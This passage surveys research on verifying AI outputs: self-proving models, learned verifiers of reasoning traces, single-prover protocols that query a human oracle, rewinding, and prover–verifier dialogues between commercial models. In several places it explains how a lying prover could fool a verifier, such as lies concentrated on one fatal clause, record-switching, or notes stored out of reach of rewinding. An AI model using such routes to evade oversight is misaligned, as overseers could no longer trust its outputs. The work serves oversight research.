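The number 6 is a common divisor of 12 and 18. The equation −12 + 18 = 6 shows that it is the largest, because any number that divides both 12 and 18 must also divide 6.

A prover that claims the answer is 3 will fail, because every sum of multiples of 12 and 18 is a multiple of 6. A prover that claims the answer is 12 can produce the right sum with coefficients 1 and 0, but will fail because 12 does not divide 18. Extra computing power does not help with either claim, so the soundness error is zero.

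Read literally, the published rule also accepts −6, with coefficients 1 and −1, because −6 divides both numbers. Also checking that the answer is positive easily fixes this, but the error shows that a hand-written verifier can accept wrong answers when its specification is incomplete.

The check takes two multiplications, an addition and two divisions. But a computer can also find the greatest common divisor quickly on its own with Euclid's algorithm, so this task demonstrates the method but doesn't show much need for it. Zhang and colleagues mention a better case, Freivalds' check of a matrix product. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices A and B by the school method takes a billion multiplications. To check a claimed product C, the verifier picks a random column r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr, which takes at most three million multiplications. A wrong C passes at most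 half the time, so ten repetitions reduce the risk below one in a thousand.

### Learning from accepted transcripts

Amit and colleagues propose two ways to train a self-proving model. One of them, *Transcript Learning*, uses records of exchanges that the verifier accepted. Each record contains an answer, the verifier's questions and the prover's replies. Training makes the recorded answer and replies more likely, given the preceding text.

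This raises the probability that the model reproduces the recorded proof. That probability is at most the model's Verifiability, and may be lower because other proofs can also work. For 12 and 18, the coefficients 2 and −1 are as good as −1 and 1 (24 − 18 = 6 and −12 + 18 = 6), but a model that sends 2 and −1 gets no credit if the record contains −1 and 1.

Developers can generate the transcripts by running an efficient honest prover, if one exists. Amit and colleagues cite protocols with such provers for every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time using memory that grows more slowly than the input.

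When proofs are hard to find, developers can sometimes start with a proof and construct a problem to match. For example, some cryptographic systems need a large prime p together with the prime factors of p − 1. Factoring p − 1 is hard in general, but one can choose the factors first, multiply them, add 1 and test whether the result is prime. Starting with 2, 3 and 5 gives 31, which is prime. However, a model trained on problems constructed this way may learn patterns specific to the method and do worse on problems from other sources.

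Under strong assumptions, Transcript Learning provably reaches a Verifiability of 1 − ε with a number of transcripts proportional to C²/ε², where C is the maximum number of tokens the prover sends. Doubling this maximum can therefore quadruple the number of transcripts needed. The theorem assumes that the probability of reproducing the recorded proofs is a concave function of the model's parameters, so training cannot get stuck at a local maximum that is not global. Neural networks do not generally satisfy this assumption.

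### Learning from the verifier's verdicts

*Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback* trains a model without recorded proofs. The model answers a question, exchanges messages with a copy of the verifier, and learns from the exchange only if the verifier accepts. Amit and colleagues prove that each update points, on average, in the direction that raises Verifiability itself, but they do not prove that training converges.

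A model that never produces an accepted proof learns nothing from this method, so training starts with Transcript Learning. The method also depends on the verifier's soundness, because a sound verifier gives the model almost no reward for wrong answers. If the verifier were unsound, the same updates would reinforce any false proofs it accepted.

### What a small model learned

The experiment used a transformer with 6.3 million parameters, trained from scratch on pairs of numbers up to 10,000. The sampling made numbers from 1 to 10 about as common as numbers from 1,000 to 10,000. The table gives results on 1,000 pairs that were not in the training data.

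| Training | Correct answer | Correct answer with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | Not applicable |
| Accepted transcripts | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcripts, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcripts with worked steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The model gave the right answer much more often than it proved it. After plain Transcript Learning, the verifier would reject 397 of the 1,000 answers, of which about 385 were right. A rejection is therefore weak evidence that an answer is wrong, although an acceptance guarantees that it is right.

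The size of the gain from verifier feedback is uncertain. Training did not start from the 60.3% model, and the paper gives the starting point as 40% in its text but 48% in a figure caption, before a rise to 79.3%. The run took four million updates and more than a month on one graphics processor. At 2,048 pairs per update, the model trained on about 8 billion sampled pairs, drawn from only 100 million possible ones.

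Worked steps helped more and took far less time, about 75 minutes per run. The model writes out the first few steps of Euclid's algorithm before giving the coefficients, and a simple program removes these steps before the verifier sees the proof. For 12 and 18, the useful steps are 18 = 1 × 12 + 6 and 12 = 2 × 6 + 0. Rearranging the first gives 6 = 18 − 12, so the coefficients are −1 and 1.

The models also proved answers for many pairs that need more steps than their training examples contained, so they had not merely learned to carry out a fixed number of steps. In a test with 68 number bases, models did a few percentage points better when the numbers were written in a base with more distinct prime factors.

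These results are relevant to the legibility tax because learning to prove answers lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, compared with about 20 in the OpenAI experiment. Private working also raised the share of proved answers by almost 36 points and hardly changed accuracy. This fits the suggestion that the 2024 prover lost accuracy partly because it had to do its reasoning inside the proof. However, the comparison is loose because Bézout coefficients are two numbers that a program checks, so they don't need to be readable to people.

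Each model also learned a single task. Amit and colleagues suggest that future work could train one general model to satisfy many verifiers.

### Learning a verifier from labelled traces

A program can check a greatest common divisor because the definition translates directly into arithmetic. In Kim and Lee's library problem, a program can confirm that 42 + 126 = 168, but it cannot check that the total over both days is the right quantity unless someone first turns the question into a formula.

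In *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) study how many examples it takes to train a verifier to judge chain-of-thought reasoning. The work is purely theoretical. A learner has a set H of candidate verifiers, each judging whether the latest step of a reasoning trace follows from the problem and the earlier steps. A candidate accepts a trace if it accepts every step. The main results assume that one candidate in H is perfect, though the learner does not know which.

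A *simple* verifier learns from random traces in which someone has marked the first faulty step, if there is one. The learner picks any candidate that judges all the examples correctly. With probability at least 1 − δ, that candidate will misjudge at most a share ε of new traces from the same source, provided the number of examples is at least

m = (1/ε) × (ln |H| + ln (1/δ))

Here |H| is the number of candidates. For a million candidates, an error rate of 1% and 99% confidence, the formula gives about 1,840 labelled traces. A candidate that errs more than 1% of the time has less than a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of getting them all right, so even among a million candidates, probably none of these survives. Because the formula depends on the logarithm of |H|, a trillion candidates would need only about 3,220 traces.

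The weakness is that new traces must come from the same source. If a model gets feedback that the verifier rejected its seventh step, it can rewrite that step and try again until the verifier accepts. Even if each faulty attempt had an independent 1% chance of passing, at least one of 100 attempts would pass 63% of the time. The verifier in the OpenAI game faced a similar change of source in every round, because each new prover wrote solutions designed to get past it.

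### Trustable verifiers

A *trustable* verifier must meet a stricter standard by rejecting every faulty trace, whoever wrote it, on all but a fraction ε of new problems. The problems, though not the traces, must still resemble those in training.

The number of examples needed depends on what the training data contain. If each problem has only a few correct traces and the data list all of them, any step that departs from the list counts as faulty, so the learner gets negative examples without further labelling. For this case, Balcan and colleagues obtain the same formula as for simple verifiers, which gives about 1,840 problems for a million candidates.

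The small number does not reflect two drawbacks. The verifier learns to reject any correct argument that is missing from the list. The learner also has to consider every possible wrong step, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁹⁴ possible steps of 20 tokens each. The formula counts only problems, not this computation.

A verifier this strict may not be weaker than the prover either. If each problem has one correct trace and the verifier rejects every departure from it, anyone can find the solution one step at a time by trying the possible steps until the verifier accepts one. A 20-step solution with 1,000 options for each step takes at most 20,000 tries. This search becomes impractical when each step has too many options, as in ordinary language.

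### The price of never accepting a faulty trace

Most problems have many correct solutions, and a realistic data set might contain only one, chosen at random. In that case, Balcan and colleagues' learner keeps every candidate verifier that accepts all the training traces, and accepts a new trace only if all the remaining candidates do. The perfect candidate is always among them, so the learner never accepts a faulty trace, but it may reject too many correct ones.

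To accept at least a share 1 − η of the correct traces on all but a share ε of problems, it is enough to have

m = (|H| × ln 2 + ln (1/δ)) / (η × ε)

Here, |H| replaces log |H|. The table compares the requirements for a million candidates, with ε and δ at 1% and η at 10%.

| Goal | Each training example | Examples that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Simple verifier | A trace with its first fault marked | 1,840 |
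| Trustable, few correct traces per problem | A problem with all its correct traces | 1,840 |
| Trustable, any number of correct traces | A problem with one random correct trace | 693 million |

A better learning method could not remove this requirement in general. Balcan and colleagues prove this with one problem whose possible traces fall into a million groups, exactly one of which is faulty. Each candidate verifier rejects a different group. The training data contain only correct traces, so 250,000 examples leave at least 750,000 groups unseen. A verifier that accepts at least half of the correct traces must accept many of these unseen groups, and the faulty one will be among them at least a third of the time.

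Some sets of candidates require far fewer examples. Suppose there are 20 rules of inference and the learner doesn't know which are valid. This gives 2²⁰ candidates, or about a million, but the learner can learn by accepting only the rules it has seen in correct traces. The number of examples it needs then grows with the number of rules instead of the number of candidates. This works because H is *intersection-closed*, meaning that for any two candidates, H also contains the verifier that accepts exactly what both accept.

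### Allowing a few accepted faults

*Verify to Amplify*, by the same four researchers and Kiriaki Fragkia, drops the assumption that problems and traces come from a fixed source. Traces can arrive in any order, even one chosen by an opponent, and an expert reveals the first faulty step after each verdict. The theory counts mistakes instead of estimating an error rate.

A learner that follows the majority of the remaining candidates eliminates at least half of them with every mistake, so with a million candidates it makes at most 19 mistakes. If the learner must never accept a faulty trace, each false alarm may eliminate only one candidate, and the learner can make up to 999,999 mistakes. The researchers therefore allow the learner to accept a limited number of faulty traces. The table shows the most mistakes of both kinds that the best learner could be forced to make.

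| Faulty traces it may accept | Upper limit for any million candidates | If exactly one of a million steps is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 1,413 | 1 |
| 2 | 181 | 1 |
| No limit | 19 | 1 |

In the last column, a learner with a budget of one can accept every step until it accepts the faulty one, which reveals the answer. This is preferable if accepting one faulty step does less harm than 999,999 false alarms, which might not be true if that step were a dangerous medical instruction.

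A small budget does not always help. The researchers describe an infinite set of candidates, based on hidden directions in d-dimensional space, for which any budget below d − 1 leaves the number of mistakes unlimited.

### Guiding a weak generator

The same paper shows how a learned verifier can improve a model that writes solutions. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of writing a correct next step whenever the earlier steps are correct. Its chance of completing a 20-step solution without an error is about one in a million. If an error-free verifier checks each step and the model retries any step that fails, allowing up to 16 attempts per step is enough to produce a correct solution 99% of the time.

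With a learned verifier, the combined system gives either a solution or "I don't know". The theorem divides a chosen error allowance between accepted faults and false alarms, in proportion to the maximum number of each that the verifier can make during training. If those maximums are one fault and 99 false alarms, an allowance of 10% means wrong solutions on at most 0.1% of problems. The other 9.9% is for false alarms, which mostly lead to "I don't know".

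The verifier has to train on exchanges it took part in. A perfect verifier never rejects a correct step, so its exchanges don't include the generator's reaction to a wrongful rejection. In one constructed example, the generator reacts by proposing a faulty step it would otherwise almost never write. A verifier that learns only from the perfect verifier's exchanges must then either reject correct steps often or accept faulty ones at a rate of at least order d/m, where m is the number of training exchanges and d measures how varied the candidates are. If the verifier trains on its own exchanges, that rate falls to about 1/m, ignoring logarithmic factors. With d = 100 and m = 10,000, the two rates are roughly 1% and 0.01%. This supports retraining the verifier against each new prover, as Kirchner and colleagues did.

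### Fixed and learned verifiers compared

No prover can fool the verifier for greatest common divisors on any pair of numbers, regardless of the training data. But this guarantee exists only because mathematicians already had a proof system for the task. A learned verifier can in principle check anything that experts can label, including arguments in ordinary language, but its guarantees depend on assumptions that may be false.

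The most important assumption is that H contains a perfect verifier. In one example, Balcan and colleagues let H be a collection of K language models, which assumes that at least one of them judges every step correctly. If none does, even the strictest learner will accept a faulty trace that all K models accept. Without a perfect candidate, Balcan and colleagues can guarantee only that a simple verifier comes within ε of the best candidate's error rate. For a million candidates and ε = 1%, their argument requires about 380,000 labelled traces, and if the best candidate errs on 5% of traces, the chosen one may err on 6%.

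The size of H is also a problem, because a neural network can represent far more than a million candidates. If H contained every setting of a model with a billion 16-bit parameters, the formula for simple verifiers would require about 1.1 trillion labelled traces. Networks often learn well from far fewer examples than such worst-case formulas require, but the formula then doesn't justify trusting those networks.

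In practice, developers judge trained verifiers by their average performance on test sets. Zhang and colleagues note that this average can hide systematic failures. Balcan and colleagues suggest that a learned verifier could replace the fixed one when training a prover. The prover's accepted answers would then be only as trustworthy as the learned verifier. Another option is to keep a fixed verifier and have it query a person for the few judgements that no program can make.

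## Single-prover proofs that consult human judgement

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) presents protocols in which a single untrusted prover does the whole task and a fixed verifier checks the result by asking a person a small number of questions. As with self-proving models, soundness comes from a mathematical proof rather than from training.

The main example is a long legal contract written by a language model. Training the model requires a label saying whether each contract is correct, which depends on human judgement of every passage. If one contract takes 10,000 judgements, paying a lawyer to make them all for a single training label would cost too much. Instead, the model acts as the prover and claims that the contract would pass a full review, and the verifier has to test that claim with far fewer judgements.

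The lawyer is an oracle here, a source of answers that the prover and verifier can both query but not inspect. A database such as the web could be another. The rest of the task is an ordinary program, known to both parties, which generates the queries and combines the answers into a verdict.

### Why classical proofs fail

The classical proof systems for PSPACE translate each step of a computation into polynomial equations, which the verifier tests at random points. This works only if every step has a complete mathematical description, and nobody can write one for a lawyer's judgement of whether an indemnity clause is reasonable.

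A result *relativises* if it stays true for any oracle that all the parties, including a cheating prover, can query. The theorems that interactive proofs cover PSPACE and that two separated provers cover NEXP do not relativise. Hammond and Adam-Day's complexity classes for nip and mnip rely on these two theorems, so those classes do not carry over to tasks that depend on human judgement. Chen, Kalai and Xi quote the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that an interactive proof result must relativise to be relevant to AI safety.

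### Debate and its honest opponent

Debate does relativise, which is one reason researchers turned to it. In a simple debate about the contract, one prover writes down answers to all 10,000 questions, and the other picks out one it says is wrong. The verifier asks the lawyer only that question and rules against whichever prover was mistaken.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved in 2018 that debate covers PSPACE even with an oracle, but their provers had unlimited computing power. In 2024, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced doubly-efficient debate, in which the provers run in polynomial time and the verifier does much less work than they do. The contract example comes from their paper.

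Chen, Kalai and Xi object that debate needs two equally able provers with a real incentive to argue, one of whom must be truthful. If the second prover overlooks the wrong answer or keeps quiet about it, the lawyer never hears the question. Irving and colleagues had acknowledged that truthfulness depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute. Later work on "obfuscated arguments" gives reason to doubt that this holds, because a dishonest debater can sometimes build an argument whose flaw is very hard to find.

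### What a single prover cannot do

One prover cannot replace debate for every task. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025) proved this in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* for computations that query a random oracle, whose answers are random but fixed. No single-prover protocol lets a verifier check every such computation while doing much less work than the computation itself. This holds even if the prover and verifier can exchange many messages and a cheating prover has limited computing power.

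Intuitively, some outputs depend on every answer. Suppose a contract passes only if all 10,000 judgements are favourable, and exactly one is not. A lying prover reports that one as favourable too. A verifier that checks 100 answers at random has a 1% chance of finding the lie, and would have to check 9,900 to find it 99% of the time. Choosing the questions more cleverly would not help, because random answers follow no pattern. In a debate, the honest opponent would point to the lie.

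This rules out a single protocol that works for all computations, but not protocols for special cases. Chen, Kalai and Xi give protocols for two such cases. In one, the computation tolerates some wrong answers. In the other, the oracle's answers follow a simple algebraic rule.

### Computations that tolerate wrong answers

A computation is ε-*robust* if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. If a changed answer leads the program to ask different questions later, the new questions get their true answers unless those answers are changed too.

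Chen, Kalai and Xi consider this a natural assumption for human judgement. People make mistakes, and a verdict that a few mistakes could reverse would not mean much. They suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, for example by rephrasing a question or taking the majority answer from several people.

Robustness helps the verifier because it forces a lying prover to lie often. With a tolerance of 1%, a record of 10,000 answers must contain more than 100 wrong ones to get a bad contract passed, so a random check finds a wrong answer more than 1% of the time. The chance of finding none is at most 37% after 100 checks and 1% after 460. A contract with 10 million judgements needs no more checks, because the prover would have to give more than 100,000 wrong answers. The lawyer therefore answers on the order of 1/ε questions, where ε is the tolerance, or about 100 here, however long the contract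 is.

### Recording, spot-checking and binding

The simplest version of the protocol covers programs whose questions depend only on the contract, not on earlier answers. The prover runs the program in full and records every question and answer. It then gives an interactive proof of proximity, a proof for verifiers that can read only a small part of their input. This lets the verifier detect records that are far from every record that would make the program pass the contract. At the end, the verifier learns which entries to read, again on the order of 1/ε of them.

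The prover sends those entries, and the verifier puts each question to the lawyer and rejects if any answer differs from the prover's. The prover must also show that the program would have produced these questions. Otherwise the prover could replace a hard question about the liability cap with an easy one about the date format and answer truthfully. A classical interactive proof is enough for this step because choosing the questions doesn't involve an oracle.

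In a real review, later questions often depend on earlier answers. If the lawyer says that the definition of confidential information covers client lists, the program's next question might be whether an exception in clause 12 undermines that coverage. Checking that this was the right question requires the lawyer's earlier answer, so a classical proof no longer works.

Chen, Kalai and Xi handle such programs recursively, sorting the questions into levels so that each question depends only on answers from lower levels. The prover first gives a proof of proximity for the verdict, and the verifier reads some entries from every level. Another proof of proximity then shows that the questions the verifier read at the top level follow from the answers below. The process repeats one level at a time until it reaches the lowest level, where the questions depend only on the contract and a classical proof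 suffices.

Recursion gives a cheating prover a loophole. A proof of proximity shows only that some acceptable record is close to the true one. There may be many such records, and the prover could answer each of the verifier's requests from whichever suited it best. To prevent this, the prover must send a checksum of each level's record at the start.

Suppose the true answers to four questions are 1, 1, 1, 1 and the prover can change one answer without being caught. It could switch between the records 1, 0, 1, 1 and 1, 1, 0, 1 depending on which entry the verifier requests. To prevent this, the verifier can require the prover to first send two numbers, the sum of the answers and the sum of each answer multiplied by its position. The first record gives 3 and 8, and the second gives 3 and 7. Any two records that disagree in one or two places differ in at least one of these sums, so at most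 one record within one change of the truth can match both. Chen, Kalai and Xi's checksums extend the idea to larger numbers of changes.

### The cost of extra levels

The recursive version needs more human judgements as the number of levels grows. With a tolerance of 1%, one level takes on the order of 100 questions and five levels take about 1,140, ignoring constants and the factor for extra certainty. If every question depended on the one before it, there would be as many levels as questions, and the verifier would ask the lawyer more questions than the full review requires.

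The verifier's own computing work grows too, although the recursion saves the lawyer's time. For 10,000 judgements and a tolerance of 1%, the checksum must distinguish records that differ in up to 200 places, which takes at least 200 numbers per level.

A third version uses cryptography to avoid both drawbacks. The prover sends a short fingerprint of its whole record, made with a hash tree. It can later reveal any single entry and show that the entry belongs to that record. To change an entry afterwards, it would have to find two inputs with the same hash, which should be infeasible. The prover then gives a standard cryptographic argument that it knows a record that matches the fingerprint, contains the questions the program would ask, and leads to a pass.

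The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random and asks the lawyer those questions. With a tolerance of 1%, that is exactly 200 questions, however many judgements or levels the task has. This version best supports the claim that the number of human queries need not grow with the task. The theorem guarantees only that a cheating prover fails at least half the time, but more random checks would reduce the risk.

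The guarantee also covers only provers that run in polynomial time, whereas the other two versions are sound against provers with unlimited computing power. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) doubt that AI oversight should depend on cryptographic assumptions, which they argue AI is bringing under increasing scrutiny. They cite AI-discovered arguments against the exponential time hypothesis (a standard assumption about how hard certain problems are) and a faster attack on elliptic-curve cryptography that works only if those arguments are right. Neither example is directed at hash functions, which this version of the protocol uses.

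### One fatal clause

Robustness is a poor fit for many contracts. Suppose a contract has 9,999 acceptable passages and one clause that makes the client liable for unlimited damages. The program should reject the contract, but changing one answer would reverse the verdict, so the computation is not robust to even a 0.01% error rate.

If the verifier used the cryptographic protocol with a tolerance of 1%, a prover that lied only about the fatal clause would pass all 200 checks 98% of the time. A tolerance low enough to be safe would require more than 20,000 questions, over twice as many as a full review would take.

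The redundancy that Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest does not solve this problem. If five lawyers judged every passage and the majority decided, a prover would have to change three answers about the fatal clause instead of one. But the total would rise from 10,000 answers to 50,000, so the share it had to change would fall from 0.01% to 0.006%. Majority votes protect against scattered human mistakes, but a lying prover can put all its false answers in one place. Asking extra questions only about the fatal clause would help, but a verifier that could single out that clause could ask the lawyer about it directly.

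A less strict program might pass any contract with at least 95% favourable judgements, so a contract with 80% would fail by a wide margin. However, Chen, Kalai and Xi require robustness on every possible contract, and the result for a contract at exactly 95% would depend on a single judgement. Guan and colleagues require robustness only for the contract under review, which is more realistic, but the verifier then needs some reason to believe that this contract is not a borderline case.

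A prover also adds little for such a simple program, because the verifier could estimate the favourable share to within about six percentage points by asking the lawyer about 200 random passages. The protocol is useful mainly for programs that process the answers in more complicated ways, but the robustness of those programs is also the hardest to establish.

### Predicting the lawyer

In the theory, an honest prover gets all 10,000 answers from the oracle. In practice, the protocol saves the lawyer work only if the prover can predict most of those answers instead of asking for them. The predictions must be very accurate because the verifier rejects after a single mismatch. A model that predicted 99% of the answers correctly would pass 200 checks only about 13% of the time. To pass 90% of the time, it would need to be right on about 99.95% of questions, and the lawyer would also have to answer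 consistently.

Robustness protects the verdict from a few wrong answers, but the verifier still rejects a prover that gives a wrong answer during a check. A natural fix would be to allow a few mismatches and require a more robust computation to compensate, but Chen, Kalai and Xi do not analyse that variant.

The verifier also needs the program, which fully specifies what questions to ask about a contract and how to combine the answers. A sound proof shows that this program would have passed the contract, which is reassuring only if the program is a good test. Chen, Kalai and Xi leave open the problem of tasks that nobody knows how to specify.

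### Oracles that follow a polynomial

The other special case drops the robustness requirement and assumes instead that the oracle's answers follow a polynomial of low degree. Two different polynomials of degree D can agree at no more than D points, so comparing them at one random point from a large set will almost certainly show that they differ.

The prover encodes its list of questions as a polynomial G and its list of answers as a polynomial F. It commits to both and proves that the program passes the contract if it asks the questions in G and receives the answers in F. The verifier then picks a random point u, obtains G(u) and F(u) from the prover, and queries the oracle once to check that its answer to G(u) is F(u).

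One false answer among 10,000 makes F the wrong polynomial, and the two sides of the check then disagree at nearly every point. If the oracle has degree 20, they can agree at no more than 200,000 of the roughly 1.8 × 10¹⁹ available points, so the chance of missing the lie is at most about one in 90 trillion. This protocol would therefore catch a lie about the fatal clause. It too relies on cryptography and is sound only against polynomial-time provers.

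A lawyer's answers do not form a polynomial, and the point G(u) is usually neither one of the program's questions nor a meaningful question at all, so the lawyer could not answer it. Databases fit better because any table of values can be extended to a polynomial. If a table has the value 3 at position 0 and 5 at position 1, the line 3 + 2u fits both entries and gives 23 at u = 10. The value 23 is not in the table, and calculating it takes both entries. For a database the size of the web, someone trustworthy would have to do that calculation over a vast number of entries. Chen, Kalai and Xi present the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

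### Signed answers

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) avoids the impossibility result in another way, with a protocol in which the oracle digitally signs each answer. The prover can then show that it holds a validly signed answer to every question, so the verifier does not need to repeat any question. The protocol works for every computation, including one that depends on a single fatal clause, and does not need an honest opponent.

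However, the verifier has to trust the signer, and a lawyer must still make all 10,000 judgements before signing them. Signatures therefore reduce only the verifier's work. They are useful when the judgements already exist and many people need to rely on them.

Chiesa and colleagues developed signed oracles mainly for privacy. They proved that without signatures, some computations that use a random oracle have no zero-knowledge proof, even if the verifier can run for as long as the computation does. In one of their examples, a company wants to prove to a partner that a secret molecule passes a laboratory test. If the partner ordered the test, it would have to submit the molecule and would learn its structure. Hammond and Adam-Day's zero-knowledge protocol, zk-nip, would face the same obstacle on tasks that require outside judgements.

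### Rewinding the prover

Guan and colleagues, including two of the three researchers behind *How to Avoid Debate*, replaced the checksums and hashes with a method that works only if the prover is software. The verifier saves a snapshot of the prover, asks for one entry of the record, then restores the snapshot before asking for another. The restored prover has no memory of earlier requests, so it cannot adapt its answers to them. Ben-Or and colleagues achieved something similar by questioning two provers in separate rooms.

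With rewinding, the protocol again needs on the order of 1/ε oracle queries, regardless of the number of levels, and is sound against provers with unlimited computing power. The guarantee fails if the prover can store notes somewhere the verifier does not reset, as an AI agent with access to files or the internet could.

Guan and colleagues also ran an experiment, which Chen, Kalai and Xi had left to future work. Their oracle was a small classifier trained to recognise handwritten digits from six visible pixels, which it did with 59.4% accuracy. The program showed the classifier many random six-pixel views of one image and tested whether a majority of its answers matched a proposed digit.

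The verifier's median number of queries stayed between 74 and 80 as the number of views rose from 256 to about 67 million. The chance of accepting a false result was below one in a trillion. So few queries were enough because these computations tolerated about 30% wrong answers. By the same formula, a tolerance of 1% would have required about 2,830 queries.

The result confirms the arithmetic but provides little evidence about oversight. Guan and colleagues selected 50 images whose computations were robust, and they measured robustness by looking at all the answers, which a real verifier could not feasibly do. They also acknowledge that the verifier could have estimated the majority from about as many random views without any prover. The prover was a program that carried out the protocol's calculations and took about 60 times as long as running the computation directly. Nobody in this line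 of work has yet used one of the protocols to train a model as a prover, so it is unknown whether a language model could learn that role.

### Refereed learning

*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) keeps two competing provers and assumes that one is honest. The verifier has to choose the better of two models when the correct answers are expensive to obtain. For example, the models might predict how proteins interact, where checking a single prediction takes a laboratory experiment.

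In the simplest version, the researcher sends a sample of proteins to both provers, and each reports what the models predict and what the experiments would show. If the provers disagree, the researcher checks one disputed value and then relies on the prover that was right about it. A single exposed lie identifies the dishonest prover, so the researcher needs at most one experiment, compared with hundreds of human judgements in the robust single-prover protocols.

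If both models are very accurate, they may disagree on only one protein in a million, and a random sample of 1,000 will almost never include one of those proteins. Canetti and colleagues therefore designed a procedure that uses the provers to sample at random from only the proteins on which the models disagree. The researcher can then pick a model whose error rate is at most 1 + ε times that of the better one, using on the order of 1 + 1/ε² samples, or about 100 for ε = 0.1. With a single prover, a comparable guarantee would require the correct answers for almost all possible proteins.

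The procedure can take the provers exponential time, and Canetti and colleagues show that no general method avoids this. The work is entirely theoretical. It also depends on the assumption that Chen, Kalai and Xi wanted to remove, because if two provers reported the same false values, the researcher would see no disagreement and run no experiment.

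## Prover–verifier dialogue without training

A trained language model can also act as a prover if it is instructed to. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) gave commercial models such instructions and used the resulting dialogues to decide which answers to report and which to withhold, a method they call Prover–Verifier Deliberation. Unlike the players in nip, neither model is trained on the exchange.

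The three researchers released that work in May 2026. In September, they published a theory of a related dialogue in which the verifier is a person who sometimes makes mistakes. The theory's guarantees do not cover the dialogues between models, because the model verifiers do not run any check with a known chance of exposing an error.

### Sub-claims and challenges

The prover answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with a one-sentence statement, three to five sub-claims that a reader could check separately, and a short paragraph of reasoning. The verifier then accepts the answer, rejects it, or challenges the sub-claim it finds most doubtful. After a challenge, the prover defends that sub-claim and may change its answer. If the verifier reaches no verdict within twelve turns, the answer counts as rejected.

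Sedoc and colleagues count an answer as high-confidence only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it. They treat a change under questioning as a sign that the prover was unsure.

One dialogue is about designing a quick test for an outbreak of a retrovirus, a virus whose genes are made of RNA. The prover chooses to copy the RNA into DNA, sequence the copy and build a test from it. The verifier objects that modern machines can read RNA directly. The prover concedes this but replies that copying is the validated practice under current regulatory norms, and the verifier accepts. The answer is right, but the verifier has no source to check the claim about regulation against.

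### Results on graduate-level science

The main test used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as the verifier, 77% of answers were high-confidence (the method's coverage), and 84.2% of those were right (its precision). OpenAI's GPT-5.4, paired with GPT-5.4-mini, reached 97.6% precision at 43% coverage.

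The table compares the dialogue with other ways of choosing which answers to report. Self-consistency samples eight answers to each question from the model and reports the answer if all eight agree. In the debate baseline, three copies of the model see each other's answers and report one if they converge. Reflexion has the model criticise its own answer and reports that answer if the model doesn't change it. In the one-call version of the dialogue, Sonnet writes both sides in a single response.

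| Method | Model calls per question | Coverage | Precision | Accuracy on withheld answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet questioned by Haiku | about 3 | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% |
| Same, with at least one challenge | about 6 | 65% | 89.9% | 60.9% |
| Sonnet in both roles, one call | 1 | 63% | 83.9% | 70.3% |
| Sonnet, self-consistency | 8 | 72% | 91.5% | 62.5% |
| Sonnet, debate | 9 | 95% | 85.7% | 33.3% |
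| Sonnet, Reflexion | up to 5 | 93% | 82.6% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.4 questioned by GPT-5.4-mini | about 3 | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro questioned by Flash-Lite | about 4 | 57% | 97.3% | 90.7% |

Sedoc and colleagues describe the dialogue as comparable to self-consistency at a fraction of the cost. It is cheaper, but the basic version made twice as many errors as self-consistency, with 24 wrong out of 152 reported answers compared with 12 out of 142. The stricter version had 13 wrong out of 129, so it covered fewer questions than self-consistency and was slightly less precise.

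They also argue that the two methods measure different things: self-consistency measures whether a model repeats its answer, and the dialogue measures whether its argument withstands questioning. Comparing the two methods' results partly supports this. Where all eight samples agreed, 96.3% of the answers that the stricter dialogue accepted were right, compared with 62.9% of those it did not accept. Where the samples disagreed, the figures were 59.1% and 58.8%. The verifier's approval was therefore informative only when the model answered consistently, though the comparison for inconsistent answers rests on just 56 questions.

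The one-call version tests whether the verifier needs to be a separate model. Its precision was almost the same as the basic dialogue's, but it covered 28 fewer questions and withheld many more correct answers. When the instructions did not require at least one challenge, the single model accepted every answer it had written.

The reported figures for Sonnet and Haiku are inconsistent. An appendix to the same paper gives 93.5% precision at 54.5% coverage for this pairing on the same questions, and the September paper uses those figures instead. Neither paper explains the difference. About one reported answer in six is wrong under the first result, compared with one in fifteen under the second.

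The GPT pairing's high precision comes in large part from the mix of subjects. GPT-5.4 was much better at physics than at chemistry, and GPT-5.4-mini accepted 60 of the 86 physics answers but only 15 of the 93 chemistry answers. Reporting only the physics answers, all of them, would have given 95.3% precision at the same 43% coverage without any dialogue. The questioning was more useful within chemistry, where all 15 accepted answers were right, compared with 54% of the other chemistry answers.

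### Why selection does not raise accuracy

Sorting answers into reported and withheld ones raises precision only because the withheld answers are wrong more often; it does not correct any answers. In the basic dialogue, Sonnet got 128 of the 152 reported answers right and 24 of the 46 withheld ones. Together that is 152 of 198, or 76.8%, close to the 78.8% from the one-call version.

The prover could raise its accuracy by correcting itself when challenged, but this hardly happened. The counts in Zhang and colleagues' September paper imply that Sonnet had 151 right answers before questioning and 147 afterwards. GPT-5.4 went from 153 to 154, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 190 to 187.

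Sedoc and colleagues suggest passing the 46 withheld questions to a stronger model or a person, though they did not build this second stage. Even if it answered all of them correctly, overall accuracy would reach only 87.9%, because the verifier had already accepted 24 wrong answers.

### When acceptance stops meaning anything

Sedoc and colleagues also used 513 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder collection of expert-level academic questions. Sonnet answered 20.1% of them correctly. The answers that Haiku accepted without revision were right less often (15.2%) than the rest (22.3%).

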